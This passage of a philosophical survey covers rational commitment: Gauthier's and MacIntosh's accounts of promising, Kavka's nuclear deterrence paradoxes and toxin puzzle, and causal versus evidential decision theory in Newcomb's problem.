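Accepting this solution also means conceding a good deal to Parfit, because it drops the claim that helping Nell is rational for a man with Frank's original aims. Instead, such a man should give himself different aims, and he then acts rationally by his new standards. A believer in the Self-interest Theory can agree that Frank should change his aims. Whether the believer will also agree that Frank then acts rationally in helping Nell depends on whether getting what Frank now wants makes his life go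 better. If it doesn't, helping Nell is still worse for Frank and so irrational under the Self-interest Theory, like Kate's bouts of overwork.

MacIntosh's theory may also disappoint those who were glad to see Gauthier separate promises from threats. A person can acquire a desire to carry out a threat in the same way that Frank acquires a desire to keep his promise, and MacIntosh accepts that his theory makes both rational. He claims to achieve what Gauthier thought impossible, since every choice is now the best one by the preferences the agent has when she makes it. But this is not quite what Gauthier thought impossible, because Gauthier wanted a person's life to go as well as possible by a single aim throughout, while MacIntosh gets agreement across time by letting the aim change.

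### Asking what "we" should do

The starting point of all these replies is Frank on his own, and the question is how helping Nell could serve his aims. More recent work has questioned this starting point. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (*Dialogue*, 2016) that constrained maximization is best understood as a kind of *team reasoning*, in which people ask what they should do together before asking what each should do.

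His main example is about two footballers on the same team. One has the ball and can pass it left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet it. The chance of a goal is 10 percent if both choose left, 11 percent if both choose right, and zero if they choose differently. Obviously both should choose right. But suppose the coach tells them this, and the first player asks why *he* should choose right. It is a good move only if his teammate chooses right too, and the teammate can say the same about him. On the ordinary theory of individual choice, neither has a decisive reason to choose right, although they want exactly the same thing. They would have one if they asked "What should we do?"

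Gauthier reserved constrained maximization for Prisoner's Dilemmas, where interests conflict, and thought that coordination problems like this one required no change in the theory of rational choice. Sugden thinks that the same principle should apply to both. He also rejects the objection that it is incoherent to call cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma rational. That objection depends on the assumption that a person's utilities already represent what she will choose in the game. But they can instead represent what she would choose if she had nobody else's choices to consider, which leaves open how she should choose when another rational person is involved.

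Gauthier moved in a similar direction in an *Ethics* article for the twenty-fifth anniversary of *Morals by Agreement*, where he replaced constrained maximization with what he called Pareto optimization. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Harvesting together is Pareto-optimal for Frank and Nell, and harvesting alone is not.

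If Frank asks what he and Nell should do, the answer both before and after she helps him is that they should bring in both harvests. Team reasoning never gives him grounds to drop the disposition to cooperate once it has served its purpose, because it never justified cooperation by what the disposition would bring him. But it can't persuade someone who doesn't already think of himself as one of a pair. Frank has every reason to think this way while he is asking for Nell's help. Once his own crops are in and he has started packing for Florida, he may naturally ask what *he* should do, and team reasoning gives him no grounds to reject that question. If Nell can foresee this, she is no better off than when he was a straightforward maximizer.

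## Nuclear deterrence and the toxin puzzle: intentions that cannot be formed at will

Nell would not help Frank because she could foresee that he would change his mind once his own crops were in. Frank could foresee it too, and this may have been the greater obstacle, since it is hard to see how anyone can sincerely intend to do something that he expects to decide against. Gregory Kavka, who reviewed *Morals by Agreement*, devised two cases of this difficulty, in which an agent would benefit from intending to do something that she will have good reason not to do when the time comes. Unlike Ruth and Maria, who already had dispositions they would have gained by losing, Kavka's agents want to acquire a disposition that they know they will later want to drop.

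### An intention worth having but not worth carrying out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation, N, whose rival has nuclear weapons. N's leaders think that only a threat of nuclear retaliation will keep the rival from attacking, and that they have to mean it, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. They also know that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be terrible. It would punish those who ordered the attack, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

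We can illustrate this with some invented figures. Suppose that N's leaders care only about keeping the total harm down, to their own people and to everyone else. An attack would do harm of 100, and retaliating would add 50. The chance of an attack is 0.5 if they have no intention of retaliating. It is 0.1 if they do intend to retaliate, and in that case they will retaliate if the attack comes. Then

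$$\text{Expected harm without the intention} = 0.5 \times 100 = 50$$

$$\text{Expected harm with the intention} = 0.1 \times (100 + 50) = 15$$

The intention reduces the expected harm by 35, and it would be worth having if it lowered the chance of an attack below one third. But after an attack, N has already suffered a harm of 100, and retaliating only raises the total to 150.

Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if she probably has to intend harm to innocent people to prevent a very harmful and unjust offense, if the intention would very likely prevent it, and if she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat if the offense occurred. In 1978 he also required that the threatened harm be no greater than roughly that of the offense. His book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) replaces this requirement with one that weighs harms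 and probabilities together, like the one above. Kavka expected few real cases, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working, but he noted that writers on strategy often said nuclear deterrence required a real intention.

His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most people assume that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka thinks this seems obvious because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But an intention can also have what he calls *autonomous effects*, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. One such effect of N's intention to retaliate is to cut the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.1. If the intention prevents an attack, the leaders never have occasion to retaliate, so they can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

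The second paradox is that rational and morally good leaders cannot form this intention, however much they want to. They know that they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. They would not be good if they didn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and they would not be rational if they did but were still disposed to retaliate. Kavka imagines them gritting their teeth and pledging to retaliate, which he counts only as *trying* to form the intention. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and a pledge doesn't change those reasons. Even if some exceptional people could acquire a disposition to act merely by pledging to, Kavka would not call the result a rational intention.

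In the 1987 version he adds that an intention is both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the act intended, and we can judge it as part of either. We would judge N's intention favorably as part of the act of forming it but unfavorably as part of the act intended. The people who could easily form it are the vengeful, who want to punish such offenses however much this harms others.

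### One verdict or two

Gauthier agreed in 1984 that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, but he drew a different conclusion from this. In MacIntosh's reconstruction of *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, Gauthier argued that since it is rational for N's leaders to intend to retaliate, retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh's first reaction is that Gauthier concludes something is true because it would be useful if it were.

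In his fuller argument, Gauthier distinguishes leaders who choose each act for its own results from leaders who first choose the most beneficial policy and then act on it. Only the second kind can deter anyone with a threat like N's. When they adopted a policy of retaliation, they allowed for the possibility of an attack, so Gauthier thought it rational for them to retaliate if one came. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) also finds in Gauthier's article the idea that people cannot become irrational merely by following through on a rational intention, if they themselves have not changed. Kroon replies that if these people reject useless killing everywhere else, their integrity is already in doubt when they form the intention.

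David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denies that the intention behind an act can make the act rational. Gauthier claims that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. This was easy to answer in Walter's case, because his policy didn't require him to burn anything, but N's policy does require retaliation after an attack. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. In our figures, forming the intention reduces the expected harm from 50 to 15, while retaliating raises the actual harm from 100 to 150. If deterrence fails, forming the intention, which the leaders ought to have done, may cause them to retaliate, which they ought not to do.

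The same people perform both acts, and Lewis asks how we should judge them. An officer in the missile fields has done what best protects his country, and he is now ready to massacre people who are mostly victims of their own government. Lewis calls such a man a strange mixture of good and evil and sees no need for a single verdict on him, unless there is a Last Judgment. He also thinks the case is "bogus" as a picture of actual American policy. Kroon, who disagrees, reads Lewis as believing that real deterrers never had such intentions.

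Lewis shows that the two verdicts are consistent, but Kavka had already accepted both. Kavka also claims that rational people who see that retaliating would be wrong cannot form the intention to do it. Lewis touches on this in a footnote. An intention has to be able to move a person to act, so to implant one in themselves, the leaders would have to implant something like a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of their desires, but Lewis argues that this would make it rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would not fit with the rest of what they want. This seems right, but it makes forming the intention look more like taking Walter's drug than making a decision.

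Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, uses Gauthier's own principle against him. As discussed earlier in connection with Ruth's meta-disposition, he argues that a retaliatory disposition is no longer the best one to have once the attack has come, so retaliating is irrational. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, it was also irrational to intend to retaliate. This reverses Gauthier's inference from the rationality of the intention to the rationality of the act. Lewis avoids the objection because he judges the intention and the act separately.

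Gauthier needs the earlier disposition to survive the attack, and MacIntosh looks for an account of intention on which it would. An intention might be a promise to oneself, but N's leaders care about harm, not about keeping such promises. It might mean having stopped thinking about the matter, but after an attack the leaders would have every reason to start again, and if they had deadened themselves to those reasons, they would be acting in a daze. Or it might be a mechanism like a dead man's switch, which would certainly work. But then nobody would be choosing to retaliate, and installing a switch isn't the same as making up one's mind.

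### Failed threats and successful promises

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defense of retaliation. He now judged a commitment by whether honoring it would leave the agent better off than if she had made none. If the rival attacks despite N's threat, retaliating brings the harm to 150, whereas without any threat it would have been 100 at worst. Retaliating fails the test, and because N's leaders can see this in advance, they cannot sincerely threaten it. Helping Nell passes the test, so Frank can sincerely promise to do it. Gauthier explains the difference by comparing what happens when each kind of commitment succeeds. Someone whose assurance works is in a good position but now has to do something to their own disadvantage, while someone whose threat works has nothing left to do.

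This made his theory easier to accept, since some critics had rejected his defense of promises because it also justified something as monstrous as nuclear retaliation. But the asymmetry needs a better reason than that, and MacIntosh asks whether it has one in his 2013 article on assuring and threatening.

He first points out that some promises fail Gauthier's test, just as N's threat does. Suppose a neighbor will be 80 percent likely to help you first, but only if you make it certain that you will help him second, whatever he does. This sounds like an ordinary promise, but one time in five you will have to help someone who has let you down. It fails the test, like the promise that Frank could not make because he might hurt his back.

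Frank and N's leaders would both have to pass up an advantage to honor their commitments, and MacIntosh finds it equally mysterious in both cases how a rational agent could do that. Frank has the consolation that he is still better off than if he had never promised, whereas leaders who retaliate have none. But leaders who refuse to threaten also give something up now, namely their best chance of avoiding an attack. Their consolation is that they will never have to bring about the worst outcome.

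MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier has in effect changed his rule for choosing intentions. In 1984 the best intention was the one with the highest expected utility. Under his 1994 test, the best intention seems to be the one whose worst case is least bad. N can suffer harm of at most 100 if it never threatens and 150 if it does, so it should not threaten, even though threatening would reduce its expected harm from 50 to 15. MacIntosh thinks both rules have some merit and that intuition does not decide between them.

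MacIntosh therefore tries to show that the 1994 theory is inconsistent. N's leaders could have themselves brainwashed into wanting revenge. Under the theory, they should do this because it would reduce the harm they can expect, but MacIntosh says it also forbids this because the resulting intention would be irrational. This objection is weaker, because Gauthier's rule concerns what people can intend given the reasons they have. It doesn't follow that they may not give themselves different reasons. Walter could rationally take a drug that would make him behave irrationally, and the leaders could likewise rationally arrange to be brainwashed.

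The asymmetry still has some principle behind it. Once Nell has helped him, Frank knows that his promise worked, and once the rival attacks, N's leaders know that their threat failed. People who care about outcomes can reasonably treat these situations differently. But the leaders' threat was a good bet, even though they lost it. Gauthier's test rules out even a good bet if losing it would require the agent to do something that left her worse off than if she had made no commitment. Under this test, N would have to accept an even chance of an attack when it could have reduced that chance to one in ten.

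### Whether a rational leader could mean it

Like Kavka's view, Gauthier's later view implies that rational leaders cannot form the intention to retaliate, even when they would benefit from forming it. Kroon wrote his article partly in reply. He agrees with Kavka and Lewis that forming the intention can be rational while retaliating is not, but he thinks fully rational leaders can form it, and he discusses several arguments that they cannot.

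One objection is that rational people are by definition disposed to act rationally, so they cannot be disposed to retaliate. Kroon answers that a disposition depends on what would happen in relevant circumstances, not in every possible one. A glass is fragile even if a physicist can describe some freak condition in which dropping it would change its chemistry and keep it from breaking. Similarly, a woman is not irrational today just because she would behave irrationally if she had Alzheimer's disease.

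Another argument is that N's leaders would be arranging to act irrationally on purpose. Kroon imagines a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic if anyone harmed her in a certain way, with disastrous results for that person. She could probably get rid of this tendency, but she keeps it because it frightens off her enemies. She seems perfectly rational. But Kroon admits that Smith does not *intend* to behave psychotically and only lets it remain true that she would, which is closer to what Walter did than to what N's leaders are trying to do.

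Kroon thinks rational choices have to agree with the correct theory of choice, but people needn't consult the theory to reach them, and in most everyday decisions they don't. Kroon therefore rejects the further claim that rational people intend to do something only after judging it rational. N's leaders, however, have already worked out that retaliating would be irrational, and it is hard to see how they can set that knowledge aside.

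The most troublesome argument starts from what the leaders can predict about themselves. Rational people are entitled to think that they are rational. So the leaders are entitled to believe that, if the attack came, they would do the rational thing and not retaliate. But people who believe they won't do something can hardly intend to do it. Kroon grants that this starting point is reasonable. The argument doesn't depend on nuclear weapons or morality, so it should work just as well when nobody else gets hurt.

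### The toxin puzzle

Kavka published such a case in *Analysis* in 1983, and *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010) sets out its terms. An eccentric billionaire shows Helen a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and she is free to change her mind once she has the money. We assume the billionaire can tell what she intends.

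Helen would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. Suppose she thinks the offer through at eleven o'clock tonight. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so if she is rational she won't, and she can already see this. To intend to drink, she would have to be settled on drinking, and she cannot be settled on something she is sure she will decide against. So at midnight she does not intend to drink, and she gets nothing. If the billionaire had offered to pay her for drinking, rather than for intending to drink, she could easily have formed the intention, and she would have ended up ill and a million dollars richer.

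Kavka concluded that "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action", much as evidence constrains our beliefs (quoted in Leonard Wapner's *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, 2024). People can still fail to do what they intend. As Somers says, someone can intend to arrive at dinner on time and then get hit by a car on the way. Helen could also intend to drink the toxin and later learn that she was allergic to something in it. But in the puzzle she can already foresee that she will change her mind, and she already has her reasons for doing so. Someone who is free to drop an intention can still form it if she doesn't expect to drop it. Helen is sure that she would drop hers, so she cannot form it. The same is true of N's leaders if they are rational and know it.

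Kavka limited his claim to cases in which a person has substantial reasons not to act. An example from Sobel, discussed by Mintoff, shows why this limit is needed. Someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and he doesn't care whether you do. You would have no reason to hand it over and a slight reason not to bother, but it seems easy to form the intention and take the nickel. Mintoff infers that forming the intention must have made it rational to hand over the pencil, since rational people don't intend to do irrational things. But the intention may be easy to form only because handing over a pencil is so little trouble that you have no particular reason to expect to change your mind. The prospect of a day of painful illness, as in the toxin puzzle, would give you such a reason.

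Somers thinks the human mind is flexible enough for Helen to earn the money anyway. She might make herself forget that she can back out, or convince herself that the billionaire is lying and will force her to drink. One of his readers suggests she sign a contract to give a million dollars to a charity she dislikes if she doesn't drink. Some of these methods might work, but only by changing what Helen believes or what she stands to lose, so they don't show that she can intend to drink the toxin just by deciding to.

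### Looking back on the plan

Gauthier thinks that Helen can decide to drink the toxin, collect the money and then drink it. He imagines that she could spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timed lock that would release the toxin in the morning. He argues that if this would convince the billionaire, the money would surely be worth a miserable night as well as a day's illness, so it must be better still for her to decide to drink and get a good night's sleep.

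Kavka could agree that this would be better if Helen could do it. On the couch she needs no reason to drink, because she has no choice in the morning, but she does need one if she has only made up her mind. Gauthier holds that her reasons for forming the intention also give her a reason to drink. Drinking is compatible with her earlier commitment, and she will be better off having committed and drunk the toxin than if she had never committed. He knows that some people find this "utterly mad", and he answers that it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. On his test, Helen's intention is like Frank's promise and unlike N's threat, because carrying it out still leaves her far ahead.

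Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, although Mintoff used Bratman's account of intention in Frank's defense. The disagreement may seem surprising because, as *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) summarizes Bratman's view, stable plans are open to reconsideration only if something unforeseen happens. Nothing unforeseen happens to Helen, since the money arrives on time and her situation in the afternoon is exactly the one she expected.

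But in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman adds what he calls a no-regret condition. Roughly, it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present inclination if one would later be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. This explains why it makes sense to resist temptation. Suppose Helen plans to swim after work, but by six o'clock she would rather go home. At bedtime she will be glad if she swam and sorry if she didn't, so she should go. If she drinks the toxin, however, she will lie awake in pain, thinking that she could have had the million dollars without drinking it. She can therefore drop the plan to drink it that afternoon without being at fault. Since she knows this the night before, she cannot form the plan.

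Gauthier and Bratman both ask Helen to look back on her plan, but they compare it with different things. Gauthier compares it with never having made the plan, so he weighs a million dollars and a day's illness against nothing. Bratman compares it with dropping the plan at the last moment, which would leave her with the million dollars and no illness. Helen faces Bratman's choice in the afternoon, so his comparison is the more natural guide to what she should do then. But it has a drawback in other cases. In Florida, Frank would regret having spent his time on Nell's crops, since he doesn't care how she gets on. Unless he has some further reason to keep his word, the condition releases him too, and Nell will again refuse to help him.

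Van Hees and Roy see the toxin puzzle as a conflict between the demand that people act consistently with their intentions and the demand that they maximize their payoffs. Gauthier gives up the second demand when it is time to drink. On Kavka's and Bratman's views, Helen can meet both demands, but she does not get the money.

### A lie detector that makes mistakes

Wapner, who considers the puzzle closely related to Newcomb's problem, asks what Helen should do if the billionaire cannot detect her intention perfectly. In his version, she states her intention on Tuesday while a brain-scanning lie detector checks whether she is telling the truth. She receives any money on Wednesday and can drink the toxin on Thursday. Let $M$ be the value of the money and $T$ the disutility of the illness. The detector correctly identifies a lie with probability $P_{sen}$, its sensitivity, and a true statement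 with probability $P_{spec}$, its specificity.

Helen can intend to drink or not, and she can tell the truth about it or lie. If she intends to drink and says so, the detector classifies her as truthful with probability $P_{spec}$, and Wapner assumes that she then drinks whether or not she has been paid. Her expected utility is therefore $P_{spec}M - T$. If she doesn't intend to drink but says she does, she is paid only if the detector misses the lie, so her expected utility is $(1-P_{sen})M$. In Wapner's example, the money is worth $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, the illness lowers her utility by $T = 100{,}000$, the sensitivity $P_{sen}$ is 0.8 and the specificity $P_{spec}$ is 0.9.

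| | Helen tells the truth | Helen lies |
|---|---|---|
| **She intends to drink** | $P_{spec}M - T$ = 800,000 | $P_{sen}M - T$ = 700,000 |
| **She doesn't intend to drink** | $(1-P_{spec})M$ = 100,000 | $(1-P_{sen})M$ = 200,000 |

According to the model, Helen should intend to drink and say so. If the detector recognized lies and true statements equally well, it would only have to be right more than 55 percent of the time for this to be her best option.

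Wapner considers this advice useless to a rational person, because Helen may not be able to do what is best for her in the model. On Thursday she will have no reason to drink, whatever is in her account. She knows this on Tuesday, so she cannot honestly intend to drink, which leaves her with the bottom row. Wapner concludes that she should claim to intend to drink and hope the detector makes a mistake. This is worth 200,000 in his example and nothing if the detector is perfect. She would do much better if she irrationally believed that drinking on Thursday could affect whether she was paid on Wednesday, because then she might really intend to drink.

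The model wrongly treats an intention as something Helen can select, as she can select what to say. It also subtracts the full harm of drinking whenever she intends to drink, although the billionaire allows her to change her mind. If she could truthfully state on Tuesday that she intended to drink and then not drink on Thursday, she could expect 900,000, which is more than any value in the table. But she cannot plan to do this, because someone who plans not to drink the toxin does not intend to drink it.

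Wapner points out that lie detectors are probably already good enough to test whether real people faced with the puzzle believe they would have to drink the toxin to show they had intended to. He knew of no study that had tested this.

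## Newcomb's problem with time to prepare

Helen's reward depended on what she intended, whereas the reward in Newcomb's problem depends on what someone has predicted the player will do. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem in 1969, having learned it from the physicist William Newcomb.

Daniel stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take both boxes or only the opaque one. On Monday a predictor scanned his brain, and that evening she prepared the boxes. If she predicted that he would take only the opaque box, she put the million in it, and if she predicted that he would take both, she left it empty. It is Tuesday. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make, and Daniel knows all this.

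Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the correlation between his choice and the prediction counts. Learning that he had taken one box would make him 99 percent sure that it was full, and learning that he had taken both would make him 99 percent sure that it was empty:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

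So under EDT he should take one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), this correlation doesn't count. The scan is over, so the probability $f$ that the opaque box is full is the same whatever he does now. Taking one box is worth $f \times 1{,}000{,}000$ and taking both is worth $f \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$, so he should take both. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted him to be as rich as possible would tell him to take both, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing.

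Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that several contemporary philosophers lean toward EDT. But the two sides largely agree about what Daniel should do if he hears about the game before the scan.

### A pill before the scan and after it

Suppose Daniel is a causal decision theorist and learns about the game early on Monday. A chemist offers him a pill that turns anyone who swallows it into a one-boxer, someone who takes only the opaque box. If he swallows it before the scan, the predictor will very probably detect that he is a one-boxer, and he can expect $990,000. If he doesn't, he remains a two-boxer and can expect $11,000. These figures are the same as before, but now they describe the effects of his choice, because the pill changes the result of the scan, which determines what the predictor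 puts in the box. So under CDT the pill is worth $979,000 to him.

If the chemist arrives on Tuesday, the pill comes too late to affect the box and will only make Daniel leave $1,000 behind, so under CDT it is worth minus $1,000. By the same calculation, if he took the pill on Monday, an antidote would be worth $1,000 to him on Tuesday, and one that worked half the time would be worth buying at any price below $500. Under CDT, he should therefore acquire the disposition on Monday and try to lose it on Tuesday, although his aims are the same on both days.

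Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit himself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He noticed that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed EDT. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was there. Many of them came to agree that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. In that version EDT recommends taking both, because Daniel can see what is in the boxes and learns nothing new from his choice. A follower of EDT who expected transparent boxes would therefore want the pill on Monday too.

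CDT gives different advice on the two days because it treats future choices differently from present ones. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow explains that a follower of CDT ignores correlations between his present options and things he can't affect, but considers them when he evaluates options he will have later. In Gallow's example, a person must drink from one of two vials. An evil genius, who is right 60 percent of the time, has poisoned the vial she predicted he would choose. For a small fee, he can follow a coin flip that she cannot predict. If he is deciding now whether his later self should pick a vial or follow the coin, under CDT he should pay for the coin. But if he is choosing now between the left vial, the right vial and the coin, he should not pay. Gallow finds it hard to see a rational ground for the difference. Similarly,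 on Monday Daniel treats his Tuesday choice as a fact about himself that the scan will probably reveal, and on Tuesday he treats it as an option that can no longer affect the box.

The pill is worth $979,000 only if it is still working on Tuesday. Suppose it leaves Daniel's judgment intact, and a shop next door sells the antidote for $10. On Tuesday he will work out that the antidote is worth $1,000 to him, buy it and take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time will usually foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so the pill will have gained him nothing. To be worth $979,000, the pill must also remove his willingness to take the antidote, unless no antidote exists. As with Frank's promise to Nell, a disposition doesn't help its owner if others can foresee that he will drop it as soon as it has served its purpose.

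### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into the periods before and after the predictor gets her information. Before she gets it, the agent can influence whether she puts the million in the box, and he needs to commit himself to one-boxing to make this as likely as possible. Afterwards, Burgess argues, the evidence unequivocally supports taking both boxes.

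To defend the second claim, Burgess has to explain why Daniel shouldn't be guided on Tuesday by the expected $990,000. He answers that this figure relies on evidence that Daniel would have only if he took one box. While Daniel is deliberating, he hasn't taken one box, so that evidence is hypothetical. The evidence he actually has gives him some value for $f$, and whatever that value is, he can expect $1,000 more from taking both boxes.

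Daniel can't commit on Monday to taking one box if he already plans to take both on Tuesday. The scan will probably detect this plan, so he is unlikely to go home with $1,001,000. In a later article, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) says that both this problem and the toxin puzzle show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. As Kavka argued about Helen, such a reason isn't enough to produce the intention. So if Daniel accepts Burgess's advice for both days, he can't follow the advice for Monday just by making up his mind. He needs the pill, or something else that will keep him from following the advice for Tuesday.

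Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes a player "in a state of torment". She wants to be a one-boxer by temperament so that the opaque box is likely to be full, but when it is time to choose, she wants "an unplanned temperament-change" so that she will take both boxes. Goldstein finds the same structure in the toxin puzzle and in the surprise examination, in which a teacher tells her pupils that they will have an exam on a day they can't foresee.

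Daniel needs the change to be unplanned because the predictor could detect a plan. If his temperament happened to change on Tuesday morning, he could leave with $1,001,000, but he can't arrange this, and he shouldn't do anything on Monday to make it more likely. The change could gain him at most $1,000, and he would expect to lose more than that if preparing for it raised the chance of an empty box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So on Monday he has good reason to eliminate even a slight chance of changing his mind if the predictor might notice it.

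A player with a way of choosing that nobody could predict would not have this difficulty. Gallow credits Reuben Stern with showing that even EDT would then recommend using it to take both boxes, because taking both would no longer be evidence of an empty box. But Daniel has no reason to think he can choose unpredictably. The predictor has been right about 99 percent of players, many of whom presumably hoped to surprise her.

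Viger, Hoefer and Viger defend one-boxing by comparing a decision to a golf swing. To hit the ball well, a golfer has to follow through after the ball has left the club. They argue that a rational decision also extends over time and has to cohere with the player's other mental states, which link the choice to the prediction through a common cause. The comparison explains very well why Daniel can't plan to switch, since a golfer who plans to stop his arms at impact will hit the ball badly. It gives less support to the claim that he should take one box on Tuesday. Once the ball is in the air, stopping the swing doesn't change where the ball lands. If a golfer could stop without having planned to, and stopping would spare him a sore shoulder, he would have no reason not to.

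Schwarz thinks that a successful commitment would turn Daniel's later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, a rational agent may end up taking one box but can't rationally *decide* to. Schwarz agrees with Burgess about Monday, but thinks Daniel would have nothing left to decide on Tuesday. If Daniel can still follow Burgess's advice to take both boxes, he has not bound himself in Schwarz's sense.

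### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Without a warning or a pill, a causal decision theorist usually leaves with $1,000, while most one-boxers leave with $1 million. One-boxers often ask "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" as an objection to causal decision theory.

The philosopher James Joyce gave an answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version, a psychologist offers people $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he predicted would refuse the offer. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel says she isn't rich because she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were that kind of person, Rachel can say yes. She wishes she had Irene's options, but she still thinks Irene was wrong to refuse the $1,000.

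In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) quotes this exchange and rejects Rachel's answer. He holds that a rational person never ends up envying another's mere choices. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded people for their genes. But the psychologist rewards anyone he expects to refuse the money, whatever their reasoning, and Rachel can refuse it too. Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy." He also asks whether a two-boxer who was confident of finding an argument that would convince her that taking one box is reasonable would spend an extra hour looking for it. He thinks this would be an odd position, because people normally reason to find out which choice is best, not to convince themselves that a particular choice is best.

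But it isn't clear that Rachel envies only a choice. Suppose the two women change places after the psychologist has made his deposits. Rachel would take the $1,000 and have $1,001,000, while Irene would refuse it and have nothing. In either position, Rachel does better than Irene would, but she lacks the opportunities Irene started with. Yudkowsky could reply that people get Irene's opportunities only by being disposed to choose as she does. Rachel already accepts this, since she agrees that it would have been better to be the refusing type last Friday, but she denies that refusing today would bring her anything.

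Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a scientist who tests medicines by giving patients different treatments and keeping everything else the same. If we vary people's acts and keep the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings them $1,000 more. If we instead vary their decision theory before the prediction is made, those whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks the dispute is about whether to test acts or decision theories, and that one can favor one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning.

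He favors testing theories. Ignorance and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd that rationality should be a further obstacle. He also rejects the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality, since she rewards one-boxing, or at least the prediction of it. In his view, those who judge acts by their effects should admit that rational people end up poorer in this game. Some do, including Schwarz, who says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that people who take one box usually leave with a million but still calls their choice irrational.

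But Greene's experiment gives the same result as the pill. Adopting a theory before the scan changes what the scan finds, and it is also rational under CDT to adopt whichever theory will do best. This doesn't explain why Daniel should act on that theory on Tuesday, when doing so costs him $1,000. He would need something like the principle Darwall found in Gauthier's work, that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

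Greene restates Gauthier's view as a rule: if following a plan would have maximized expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should now do what the plan requires. He objects that the rule doesn't specify the earlier time. If that time is Monday morning, Daniel should take one box, but if it is Monday night, after the scan, he should take both. Edward McClennen is the main defender of resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it. For him, the relevant time is when the agent made a resolution. This works if Daniel hears of the game on Monday. If he first hears of it on Tuesday, he has made no resolution and should take both boxes, so he will usually end up poor. Greene therefore thinks a successful theory has to use the commitments an agent would have made, as Christopher Meacham's does.

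Greene accepts an important limit to his argument. If the prediction was made before the player's birth, no theory the player could adopt would affect it, so the experiment would test whatever produced the player and not the player's rationality. Suppose Daniel's great-grandfather, who predicted such choices correctly 80 percent of the time, filled the boxes before Daniel was born. Under EDT, Daniel should still take one box, because that is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, but Greene's experiment gives him no reason to take only one.

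### Newcomb's Revenge

Causal decision theorists can also reply that almost any disposition is worth having if someone powerful rewards it, much as Parfit argued against Gauthier using the example of a demon. So the fact that Daniel should take the pill on Monday doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. One-boxers need to show something more specific, perhaps that their disposition is beneficial in a wide range of cases, or in all fair cases.

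Under Greene's test of fairness, a case is unsuitable for comparing theories if the reward depends on which theory a person uses, as it would if a demon killed everyone who followed CDT. Counting those deaths against CDT would be like faulting a flu treatment because someone poisoned every patient who received it. Newcomb's problem passes the test because the predictor considers only what people will do.

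Schwarz describes a case that seems to pass as well. In what he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and can take the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to find out what the player would do in the *original* problem. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if she thinks the player would take both boxes there, and nothing otherwise. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, whatever theory they hold, because the contents of the opaque box don't depend on what they choose in it. But usually only players who would take both boxes in the original problem will find the million.

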